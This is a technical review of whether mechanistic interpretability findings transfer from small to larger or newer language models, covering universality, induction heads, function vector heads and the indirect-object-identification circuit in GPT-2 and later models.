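# Transfer of mechanistic findings from older language models to newer ones

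## What does it mean for a finding about one model to hold in another?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network computes by identifying structures inside it. Most of the networks discussed here are language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what a model outputs. Nobody can work out how the model produces its outputs just by reading those numbers. A mechanistic finding is a claim about which internal structure produces a behaviour, supported by experiments that intervene on that structure.

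Researchers have made most of these findings in small models. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), which proposes a way to match mechanisms between models, reports that most work is on models of around 8 billion parameters or fewer, and that direct analysis at scale is expensive, often partial and still rare. Whether a finding from a small model applies to a larger or newer one depends on what one expects to stay the same between them.

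### The working parts

Nearly all of the language models in this literature are transformers, which process text in layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

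Here h_(ℓ−1) is the vector arriving from the layer below, Attn is what the attention heads add, and h′ is the stream after that addition. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block that transforms each position separately. In "the quick brown fox", the stream at "fox" starts as a stored vector for that word, and later layers can add the information that this fox is quick and brown. Because the stream is a running sum, a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to it.

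Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each head divides a fixed total weight among the positions it can read from and copies a mix of their information in those proportions. One of the simplest kinds of head puts most of its weight on the previous token, so at "fox" in "brown fox" it reads mostly from "brown".

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents. In the simplest case, a single neuron has a high value at the word "blue" and a value near zero elsewhere, and raising its value pushes the output towards blue things. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore usually look for directions, which are vectors in the space of a model's activations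 (the values its components take on a given input). Projecting the activations onto a direction measures how strongly the property is present. A common tool for finding many directions at once is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

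A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced a car detector to features in the previous layer. The detector responds to wheels at the bottom of the image region it covers and to car windows at the top.

To show that such a structure matters, researchers can ablate it, which means removing or neutralising a component or direction to see what the model loses. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one, a task with 120 possible answers. In one network, ablating the directions that, according to their analysis, held the main part of the answer raised the loss, a measure of error, from 0.00000238 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (about 4.8). Ablating directions they had marked as unused did not change the loss.

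Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding a refusal direction, for example, can make a chat model decline a request that it would otherwise answer. Barez and colleagues warn that this success does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. This complicates comparisons between models, because each might have several structures that can produce the same behaviour, and a researcher could find a different one in each.

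### The universality hypothesis

The expectation that findings will carry over is called universality, and its best-known statement comes from work on vision models. Olah and colleagues listed it as one of three speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their main example was the curve detector, a unit that responds to curved edges at a particular orientation. They found curve detectors in four vision networks with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. In the same networks they found a less obvious unit that responds where fine detail meets a blurred background. A couple of low-level features also appeared in networks trained on a different set of images.

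*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020) claimed that similar features and circuits form in different vision models, but called its evidence anecdotal. It argued that a proper test would characterize several features, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlated responses would not be enough, because a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to much the same photographs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) later extended the claim to attention heads in language models, citing induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

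"Analogous" can be read in many ways. Barez and colleagues divide the universality hypothesis by the level at which models converge. Weak universality holds that different models learn the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even if they encode them differently, while strong universality holds that the internal representations themselves converge towards a shared form.

What a researcher could reuse depends on which form of universality is true. If the strong form is true, fine-grained results and the methods built on them should transfer fairly easily. For example, a direction for refusal in one model should have a close counterpart in the next, and the researcher would then need to align the two coordinate systems. If only the weak form is true, a description of the algorithm transfers, so the researcher knows what to look for but has to locate the components again, and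 even a complete account of one model may fail to describe another. The survey finds good support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. It finds less support for the strong form, and most of that support comes from measures of representational similarity that recent studies have found fragile.

The networks of Chughtai and colleagues show how the weak form can hold while the strong form fails. The easiest version of their task to follow is clock arithmetic, adding two numbers a and b and keeping the remainder after division by 113. The trained network treats each number as a rotation. It picks out a frequency ω = 2πk/113 for some whole number k and then

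- stores cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb) in the vectors for the two inputs;
- combines them in its middle layer into cos(ω(a+b)) and sin(ω(a+b));
- scores every candidate answer c by cos(ω(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the right remainder.

The frequency k can be any integer from 1 to 56, and a network can use several frequencies at once. Two networks may therefore run the same algorithm at different frequencies, and a direction that represents cos(ωa) in one may have no counterpart in the other.

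Chughtai and colleagues generalised this algorithm from rotations to matrices, so that it covers any finite group (a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the reorderings of five objects). They tested it on seven groups, using two architectures and four random seeds for each combination. A seed fixes the random numbers from which training starts. Every network used the algorithm, but the matrices varied, even between networks with identical data and architecture. For reorderings of five objects, the matrices can come from six non-trivial building blocks. Over 50 seeds, two of these appeared often, three less often and one never. The number of blocks also varied between runs. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, and a later review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), relies on their result to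 reach the same conclusion.

This is a toy result, with no tests of larger models on practical tasks. When a problem has several equally good solutions, the choice between them can be arbitrary, and it is unclear how often predicting text is like that. Still, the differences between networks were limited. The list of possible parts was short and known in advance, and the networks learned some parts more often than others. A researcher examining a fifty-first network would therefore know which parts to look for.

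In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues defined strong universality as the same features and circuits arising in all similarly trained models. The 2026 survey uses the term only for representations and counts recurring circuits as evidence for weak universality, so the same finding can count towards different hypotheses in the two papers. From here on, this report uses the survey's definitions.

Whether a finding holds in another model also depends on how abstractly the algorithm is described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) starts from evidence that networks trained on clock arithmetic can have different circuits, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that they share. The abstract version is useful if it still makes predictions that could fail. But a description can be so abstract that it fits any two networks with the same outputs, and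 then nothing useful transfers. The best description is the most specific one that still holds in both models.

### Recurrence, carrying and guidance

Papers on transfer report several kinds of success, and they call for different evidence.

Recurrence means that researchers find the same kind of structure by examining another model. Curve detectors, for example, appear in both AlexNet and VGG19, and researchers found the ones in VGG19 by examining that model, without moving anything over from AlexNet. To establish recurrence properly, researchers have to repeat the interventions in the new model.

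Carrying means computing an object in one model, such as a direction, then translating it into another model and using it there. It needs translation because the axes of the residual stream have no inherent meaning. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the computation unchanged, so the seventeenth coordinate in one model does not correspond to the seventeenth in another. The two models' streams may also differ in width. A researcher therefore has to learn a map, a function that turns one model's activations into the other's. The researcher can then test whether the translated object works in the target model and how well it performs compared with an object computed there directly.

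Older findings can also serve merely as a guide to what researchers should look for. Chughtai reverse-engineered one network by hand and used what he learned to automate the analysis of many more. In such cases, the old finding is a hypothesis. It is useful if it speeds up the search, but all the evidence must still come from the new model.

None of these implies the others. A circuit can recur in another model in a form that prevents its parts from being transferred between the two, as with the two frequencies above. A transferred direction might also steer a model well even if nobody understands the circuit that uses it.

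How much the two models differ also varies. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Two seeds of one model differ only in their initial parameters. Two sizes differ in width or depth but usually share a design and data. Model families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma come from different developers, who use different data and training recipes. Architectures can differ in the form of attention they use, or as much as transformers differ from Mamba, which has no attention. *Towards Universality* (2024) looks for mechanisms that those two architectures share. Successive generations from one developer may change all of these things together, which makes it hard to tell which change removed a mechanism that has disappeared.

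If a detail varies between models trained from different random seeds, there is no reason to expect it in a new generation of models. Experiments on seeds are therefore worth running, even though no one deploys a model for its seed. They can't establish that a finding will carry over, however, because a structure that appears in every seed may still be missing from the next generation.

### When are two circuits the same?

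Suppose a researcher reports that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M link adjectives to their nouns. (Pythia is a set of openly released English language models built for this kind of research.) Trott uses this invented example in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* to ask which parts of the claim could be true of another model. The head numbers could not, because heads within a layer have no order and retraining from a new seed would reshuffle them. The layer number does mean something, but researchers have to convert it to a relative depth to apply it to a model with more layers.

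Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in two models might correspond. They correspond functionally if they do the same job, so that knocking out either has a similar effect on its model. They correspond developmentally if they appear at similar points in training, and positionally if they sit at a similar absolute layer or relative depth. They correspond relationally if they connect to other components in the same way, and configurationally if they occupy similar regions of weight or activation space. Trott treats only function as strictly necessary. Agreement on the other criteria makes it more convincing that the circuits correspond, and disagreement can be informative if it tracks a known difference between the models.

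"Same function" is ambiguous, because two models can perform the same task without their parts having the same causal role. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, using a standard task in which the model must work out which of two named people receives something. They compared GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. They then replaced the activations of chosen attention heads with those from a different prompt and recorded how often the answer changed to match that prompt. They tried all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads to find the smallest set that passed a threshold. That set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models. At a stricter threshold of 95%, it had two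 heads in some of those five models and three in others.

Part of that disagreement comes from the measure, because the count rises whenever the best pair of heads falls just below the threshold. In one model, the count went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A difference of one head is therefore weak evidence of a different algorithm. Still, the result shows that equal accuracy does not imply an equal circuit.

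*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on this same task in which different prompt templates produced systematically different circuits even within a single model. This happened in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Anyone comparing circuits across models therefore first needs to know how much they differ across prompts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a more formal approach, testing whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either.

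### Heads that attend one token back

Trott tested his framework on the simple head described earlier that attends to the preceding token, which he calls a 1-back head. He chose it because it should be useful to any language model and easy to find even in tiny ones. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each size, all trained on the same data. At 16 points in training, he fed each model English stories and computed the average share of each head's attention that went from a token to the one before it. He then followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

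Strong 1-back attention emerged at very similar times across models, at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens into a run of about 300 billion. A single curve fitted to all sizes and seeds accounted for 95% of the variance. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. These correlations somewhat overstate the similarity, since any two curves that start low and climb at about the same stage will correlate well. The narrow window of onset, between about 500 and 2,000 steps, is better evidence of regular timing. Larger models consistently developed 1-back attention slightly earlier and faster within that window, and their best heads reached a higher peak.

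The heads' positions were much less regular than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has only six layers, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little other agreement. A researcher who knew the 14M model well could have predicted quite accurately when such a head would appear in the 410M model, but could have given only a vague estimate of its layer.

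Trott measured where the heads attend but did not ablate them, so the study does not establish what they contribute to the models' predictions. By the definition given at the start, it is groundwork for a mechanistic finding. The sample is also about as favourable as one could choose, with a very simple mechanism and one family of models trained on one dataset. Trott himself presents it as perhaps a lower bound on difficulty, because if regularities did not appear here, there would be little hope of finding them elsewhere. Few other models would allow the same study, because most developers release neither extra seeds nor checkpoints from training.

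### Why it matters

After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues wrote that they had only begun to understand a single vision model. Developers replace their models much faster than that. Olah and colleagues argued that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and consult it for each new network. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, writing that without universality, each model requires a large independent effort, repeated for each task. Barez and colleagues expect the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it to widen as models scale,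 unless methods catch up.

If software could quickly map any circuit in any new model, nobody would need to extrapolate from an old one. Trott considers this objection and replies that researchers would still want a theory of what makes two models alike, and a vocabulary for the many results the software would produce. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a weaker defence of the older findings, which would be useful mainly as hypotheses to test with the software. Analysis of large models is still slow and partial, however, so anyone who wants to describe how a new model works internally soon after its release has to start with what researchers learned from an earlier one.

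## Do newer models have induction heads, and do the heads do the same work?

The heads that Trott tracked, which attend to the preceding token, are one half of a mechanism called the induction circuit. Researchers have looked for this circuit in models released from 2019 to 2026. Their results let us ask separately whether later models have induction heads and whether those heads matter as much as they did in the small models where researchers first analyzed them.

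### How the circuit works

The first paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel mentions "Mrs Dursley" more than once. When a model reaches "Mrs" for the second time, a good guess at the next token is whatever followed it the first time. In the usual notation the text has the form [A][B]...[A], where A is "Mrs" and B is the start of "Dursley". The circuit completes it in three steps:

1. At the position of B, a head in an early layer reads from the preceding position and writes into the residual stream that the previous token was A.
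2. At the second A, a head in a later layer searches for positions that carry this information. It finds B's position and puts most of its attention there.
3. The later head copies the identity of B into the stream at the second A. This raises B's logit, the score from which the model computes a token's probability.

The later head is the induction head. It uses the earlier head's output, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to build the circuit. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. It can also cause errors. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found that models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in that paragraph after they formed induction heads, because they predicted "Dursley" again.

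That paper defines an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice, where meaning and grammar are no help. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of that token (copying). For a sequence of n tokens shown twice, the prefix-matching score is

PS = (1/n) Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed over i = n+1, ..., 2n

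where α(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head at position i gives to position j. The token at position i also stood n places earlier, so the token that followed it then is at i − n + 1. A score of 1 means that the head always puts all its attention in the right place. To score copying, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, multiply the head's output by the matrices that turn it into logits. They then compare its contribution to the correct token with its contributions to the other tokens in the sequence. This captures only the direct effect, and misses anything the head contributes through later layers.

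Many studies report prefix matching alone. This is usually reasonable, because Aoyama and colleagues found that the two scores correlate highly in the models they examined, but it can mislead. In the ordinary model that *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) examined, two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the logit of the correct token. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them, also got worse results when it measured only where a head attends, not what it writes.

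### What the 2022 study established

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt to predict better, without changing its parameters. The paper measured it by comparing the loss at the 50th token of a text with the loss at the 500th. It also allowed for looser versions of the circuit, which match similar tokens instead of identical ones.

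The study followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer networks to what it called full-scale models. In those with more than one layer, the difference between the losses at positions 50 and 500 rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never developed much in-context learning.

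Two interventions strengthened the case. In the first, the researchers changed the architecture to let each head match on a blend of a token and the one before it, so step 1 no longer required an earlier head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In the second, they removed individual heads from trained small models. In those with only attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

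The paper had no such ablations for the full-scale models, and only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. It therefore rated its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large ones. As an alternative explanation, it suggested that the sudden change might be the point at which a model learns to combine layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. It also cautioned that its evidence was stronger for the moment of the sudden change than for the end of training, since much could change in between.

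### Induction heads in later models

There is good evidence that newer models have induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) scored every head for induction in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. Scores were broadly similar across model sizes. The highest score in a model rose slightly with size, while the average score of its top 2% of heads fell slightly.

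Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, examined two larger models. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, about 3% had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, and the highest score was 0.98. InternLM2-20B, from a different developer, also had heads with high scores in various layers. Crosbie and Shutova identified these heads by behaviour only and did not trace the circuit through the weights.

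*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studied Qwen2.5 models and repeated part of its analysis on Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. All four had induction heads whose predictions improved over the course of a prompt. They also had other heads that tracked which of several hidden patterns was generating the sequence, and ablating those heads made the induction heads less accurate. So in these models the induction heads are part of a larger circuit that helps determine what they copy. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) found a similar distribution of prefix-matching heads for speech and text inputs in SpiritLM, a speech model built on Llama-2-7B, although the heads' prefix-matching scores varied with the input.

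Mamba is a harder test because it has no attention and instead carries a fixed-size state from token to token. *Towards Universality* reported that Mamba's induction circuits are structurally analogous to those of transformers. The one consistent difference it reported is that information about a token enters Mamba's state at the following position. Mamba cannot have induction heads in the strict sense, but it can implement the same algorithm, as weak universality predicts.

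None of these is a frontier model. Crosbie and Shutova cite earlier work which found that some of the heads with high prefix-matching scores in OPT-66B, a 2022 model from Meta, also matter for in-context learning. OPT-66B is still far less capable than the best models, and outsiders cannot run these tests on models whose developers keep the weights private. I expect frontier models to have induction heads, since the circuit is simple and useful for predicting almost any text, but that is an extrapolation.

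### When the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues asked whether the moment at which induction heads appear can be predicted before training starts. They trained GPT-2-style models of 50 to 350 million parameters with different batch sizes (B, the number of sequences in each update) and context sizes (C, the number of tokens in each sequence), and added Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their fitted formula for the number of training tokens at which the heads begin to form is

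N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38, with T = e^13.26 ≈ 570,000

Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986. For batches of 1,024 sequences and contexts of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or 390 updates. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens by about 55% but cuts the number of updates by about 23%. Model size had no significant effect, so the formula omits it.

Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. They form only if pairs of tokens recur within a context and the second token reliably follows the first. In models trained on text with controlled statistics, the strength of the best head was more than twice as sensitive to this reliability as to the frequency of repetition. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, ordinary text contained too little repetition, and no induction heads formed.

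These results help explain why induction heads are so common. Developers train models on long contexts of natural text, which contain many repeated names and phrases. The formula for when the heads form has held across a more than hundredfold range of model sizes, but nobody has checked it on the much larger training runs behind current models.

### Heads that encode the task

Crosbie and Shutova seemed to supply the causal evidence that the 2022 study lacked for larger models. They measured in-context learning as few-shot accuracy, a model's accuracy on a task after it sees a few worked examples in its prompt. One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was 91.3% accurate. Ablating the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores reduced this to 59.7%, close to guessing, while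 ablating random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%. InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 73.4% when the high-scoring heads were ablated, and to 86.9% when random heads were.

Yin and Steinhardt argue that another kind of head is responsible for effects attributed to induction heads in such experiments. Earlier research had found that some heads produce a function vector, a compact encoding of the task that the examples demonstrate. If the prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", the vector encodes something like "give the opposite". Adding it to the model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

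To find function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. The head's function vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer.

Induction heads and function vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating many induction heads will also remove some heads that encode the task.

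To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt spared any head in the top 2% for function vectors when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. They identified function vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten examples in each prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, ablating either kind of head had similar effects.

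The scores alone would not have shown this change, because induction heads scored about as high in large models as in small ones, even though few-shot learning depended on them less in the large models.

The choice of measure explains much of the conflict with the 2022 paper. When Yin and Steinhardt used that paper's comparison of early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference was smaller in larger models. Copying a name from earlier in a document often helps a model predict the 500th token, whereas few-shot tasks require it to work out a rule and apply it to a new case.

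The order in which the heads appear during training fits this account. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up encoding tasks had high induction scores early on and lost them later, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming. The change in what these heads do confirms the 2022 paper's warning that much could change after the jump.

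### How far the ablations settle the matter

The comparison somewhat favors function vector heads. A function vector score comes from an intervention on few-shot tasks, so ranking heads by it selects those that affect few-shot answers, while an induction score only measures where a head attends on random tokens. Testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The selection method alone seems less likely to explain why the difference grows with model size.

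Crosbie and Shutova also report a result that exclusion does not address. They stopped the top 1% of heads from attending to the tokens that an induction pattern would pick out. Accuracy on the repeated-letter task fell to 65.3% in Llama-3-8B and 72.1% in InternLM2-20B, close to the effect of removing the heads entirely. This suggests that the heads improved accuracy through the induction pattern itself. However, the blocked tokens in the letter tasks included the labels of the examples, which a head that encodes the task may also need to read. Crosbie and Shutova did not compute function vector scores, so their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

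Differences between the tasks may also explain some of the disagreement. Labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" have no useful meaning, so the model has to match the new case against the examples. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translation or naming a country's capital, rely on knowledge the model already has, and the model needs the examples mainly to identify which knowledge to use. Induction heads could plausibly matter more for tasks with meaningless labels than for tasks like translation, even within one model.

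### More induction without better learning

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training that strengthens them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this in models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed copying exercises into the training text and reduced the frequency of these exercises to zero over the run. Each exercise had 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order or alternated between forward and reverse order. Models of the same size had the same training compute.

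The exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers in the two smaller model sizes, but did not reliably improve few-shot performance. Results on standard benchmarks barely changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple function tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, and was also better at predicting ordinary text.

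Sabry and Belz then ablated the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on the function tasks, compared with ablating an equal number of random heads.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | With copying exercises: induction heads | With copying exercises: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
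| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on natural text depended more on their induction heads at every size. Sabry and Belz infer that the exercises created redundant heads that could take over when others were removed. The 17% improvement after removing random heads from the smallest model shows that these figures are noisy, and the study did not separate induction heads from function vector heads. The direction of the effect is consistent, though, so training data can change how much a model relies on induction heads even when size and architecture stay the same.

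*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* shows that changing the training objective can also make induction heads scarce. In the paper's ordinarily trained model, 12 of 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 80%. With HAPAX, a training method that discourages copying, only one head did, and six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the correct token.

### Grown and looped models

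The role of induction heads does not always decline with model size, either. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a conventional 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter model with two alternatives that reuse layers. The grown model starts with four layers, and the training procedure duplicates the middle four at intervals until there are 36. The copies then train independently. The looped model has 28 distinct layers and runs eight of them twice, so each token also passes through 36 layers. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

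Kapl and colleagues found the same pattern as Yin and Steinhardt in their conventional model, whose design is based on SmolLM3, a 2025 model. Removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more to reduce how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones. Kapl and colleagues used the same exclusion method, so this is a fairly direct replication.

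In the grown and looped models, function vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks. But when Kapl and colleagues ablated larger fractions of the induction heads, few-shot performance and the advantage of late tokens both fell further in these models than in the conventional one. With 9% of heads ablated, losing induction heads also eventually hurt the prediction of later tokens more than losing function vector heads did in the grown and looped models, while function vector heads remained more important in the conventional model.

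The researchers traced the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads at the end of training to four heads in the original four-layer network. Ten of the 12 came from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication, so growth had copied an early mechanism up through the model. In the looped model, strong heads recurred in both passes through the shared layers because both passes use the same weights.

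Kapl and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that copying and looping may help a model keep using its context when it could instead memorise associations in its weights. In a separate experiment with small image-classification networks, grown and looped versions stayed better than a conventional network of equal depth at learning from examples in the prompt, but were worse at recalling fixed labels. The language-model results come from a single training run for each design, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

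Earlier work on induction heads provides a quick and dependable test for finding them in a new model. Researchers can give the model the same sequence of random tokens twice and see which heads, during the repeat, attend to the token that followed the current one the first time. The earlier work doesn't provide a comparable estimate of how much the model relies on those heads, which has varied with size, training data, architecture and the task used to measure it. Yin and Steinhardt count this variation against strong versions of universality, but the weak version doesn't account for it either, since two models can share an algorithm even if one relies on it far more than the other. Only ablating the heads in the new model will show how much it relies on them.

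## Does a circuit mapped in a small model recur in larger ones?

Researchers can test for an induction head on its own, but most tasks need many heads working together, and a larger model might have similar heads but connect them differently. The task researchers have studied in the most models is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". A 2022 study mapped the circuit that does this in GPT-2 small, and later studies have used that map as the template for other models.

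### The circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the task to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Over 100,000 test sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

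Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They inserted one head's output from the second run into the first, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other attention head. A large fall in the logit difference meant the head contributed directly to the answer. They then repeated the procedure to find the earlier heads that fed into these.

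The circuit detects which name appears twice, rules it out and outputs the other. Its heads fall into seven groups:

- Previous token heads act at the word after the first "John" and record there that the preceding token was "John".
- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and attend to the first.
- Induction heads also act at the second "John", but attend to the word after the first one, using the record left by the previous token heads.
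- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final word, "to". They read from the second "John" and write a signal that makes later heads attend less to that name.
- Three name mover heads, also at the final word, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.
- Two negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction and limits the loss when the model is wrong.
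- Eight backup name mover heads copy the right name if someone removes the regular name movers.

Here the induction heads, like the duplicate token heads, signal the position of the first "John" rather than predicting the next word. The S-inhibition heads pass this signal on. Changing the position signal accounted for at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping its position accounted for less than 8%. Someone who knew only how induction heads behave on repeated random tokens wouldn't have predicted this role.

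The map of the circuit is also incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, which is how they discovered the backups. When they kept the 26 heads and replaced every other head's output with an average, the model retained 87% of its logit difference. But when they searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found cases where the two differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the model's full logit difference. They also left the MLP blocks unexplained, even though the model fails at the task without the MLPs after the first layer. Some parts that seem new in a larger model might therefore also exist in GPT-2 small, where the mapping missed them.

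Because the circuit rules out repeated names, Wang and colleagues predicted that the model would make more errors when both names were repeated. They inserted a short sentence about Mary between the part that introduces both names and the part in which John gives something away. On these passages the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added another "John" instead of another "Mary", the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

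### GPT-2 medium and a second task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and almost three times as many parameters. They found every component that Wang and colleagues had described. This is recurrence in the full sense because they repeated the interventions in the new model and identified each group of components by its function.

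The negative name mover heads behaved differently in the two models. In GPT-2 small, they attend to the right name and lower its logit, which hurts performance. GPT-2 medium has one active negative mover, which helps performance because it attends to the second mention of the wrong name and lowers that name's logit instead. This head was the most important single head for the logit difference. The earlier heads that influence it are mostly different from those that influence the ordinary name movers. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be able to control the two kinds of head separately, and that this could be a result of scale, but a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish whether scale is the cause.

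They then tried a task that looks unrelated. The prompt lists, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of the pencil. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colors but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2% for either task, 25 (78%) did so for both. In both tasks, the same heads detected the repeated word and the same heads copied the answer. The main difference was in the step between these two. On the color task, the S-inhibition heads gave no useful signal, and three other heads directed the mover heads' attention toward the right word instead of away from the wrong ones.

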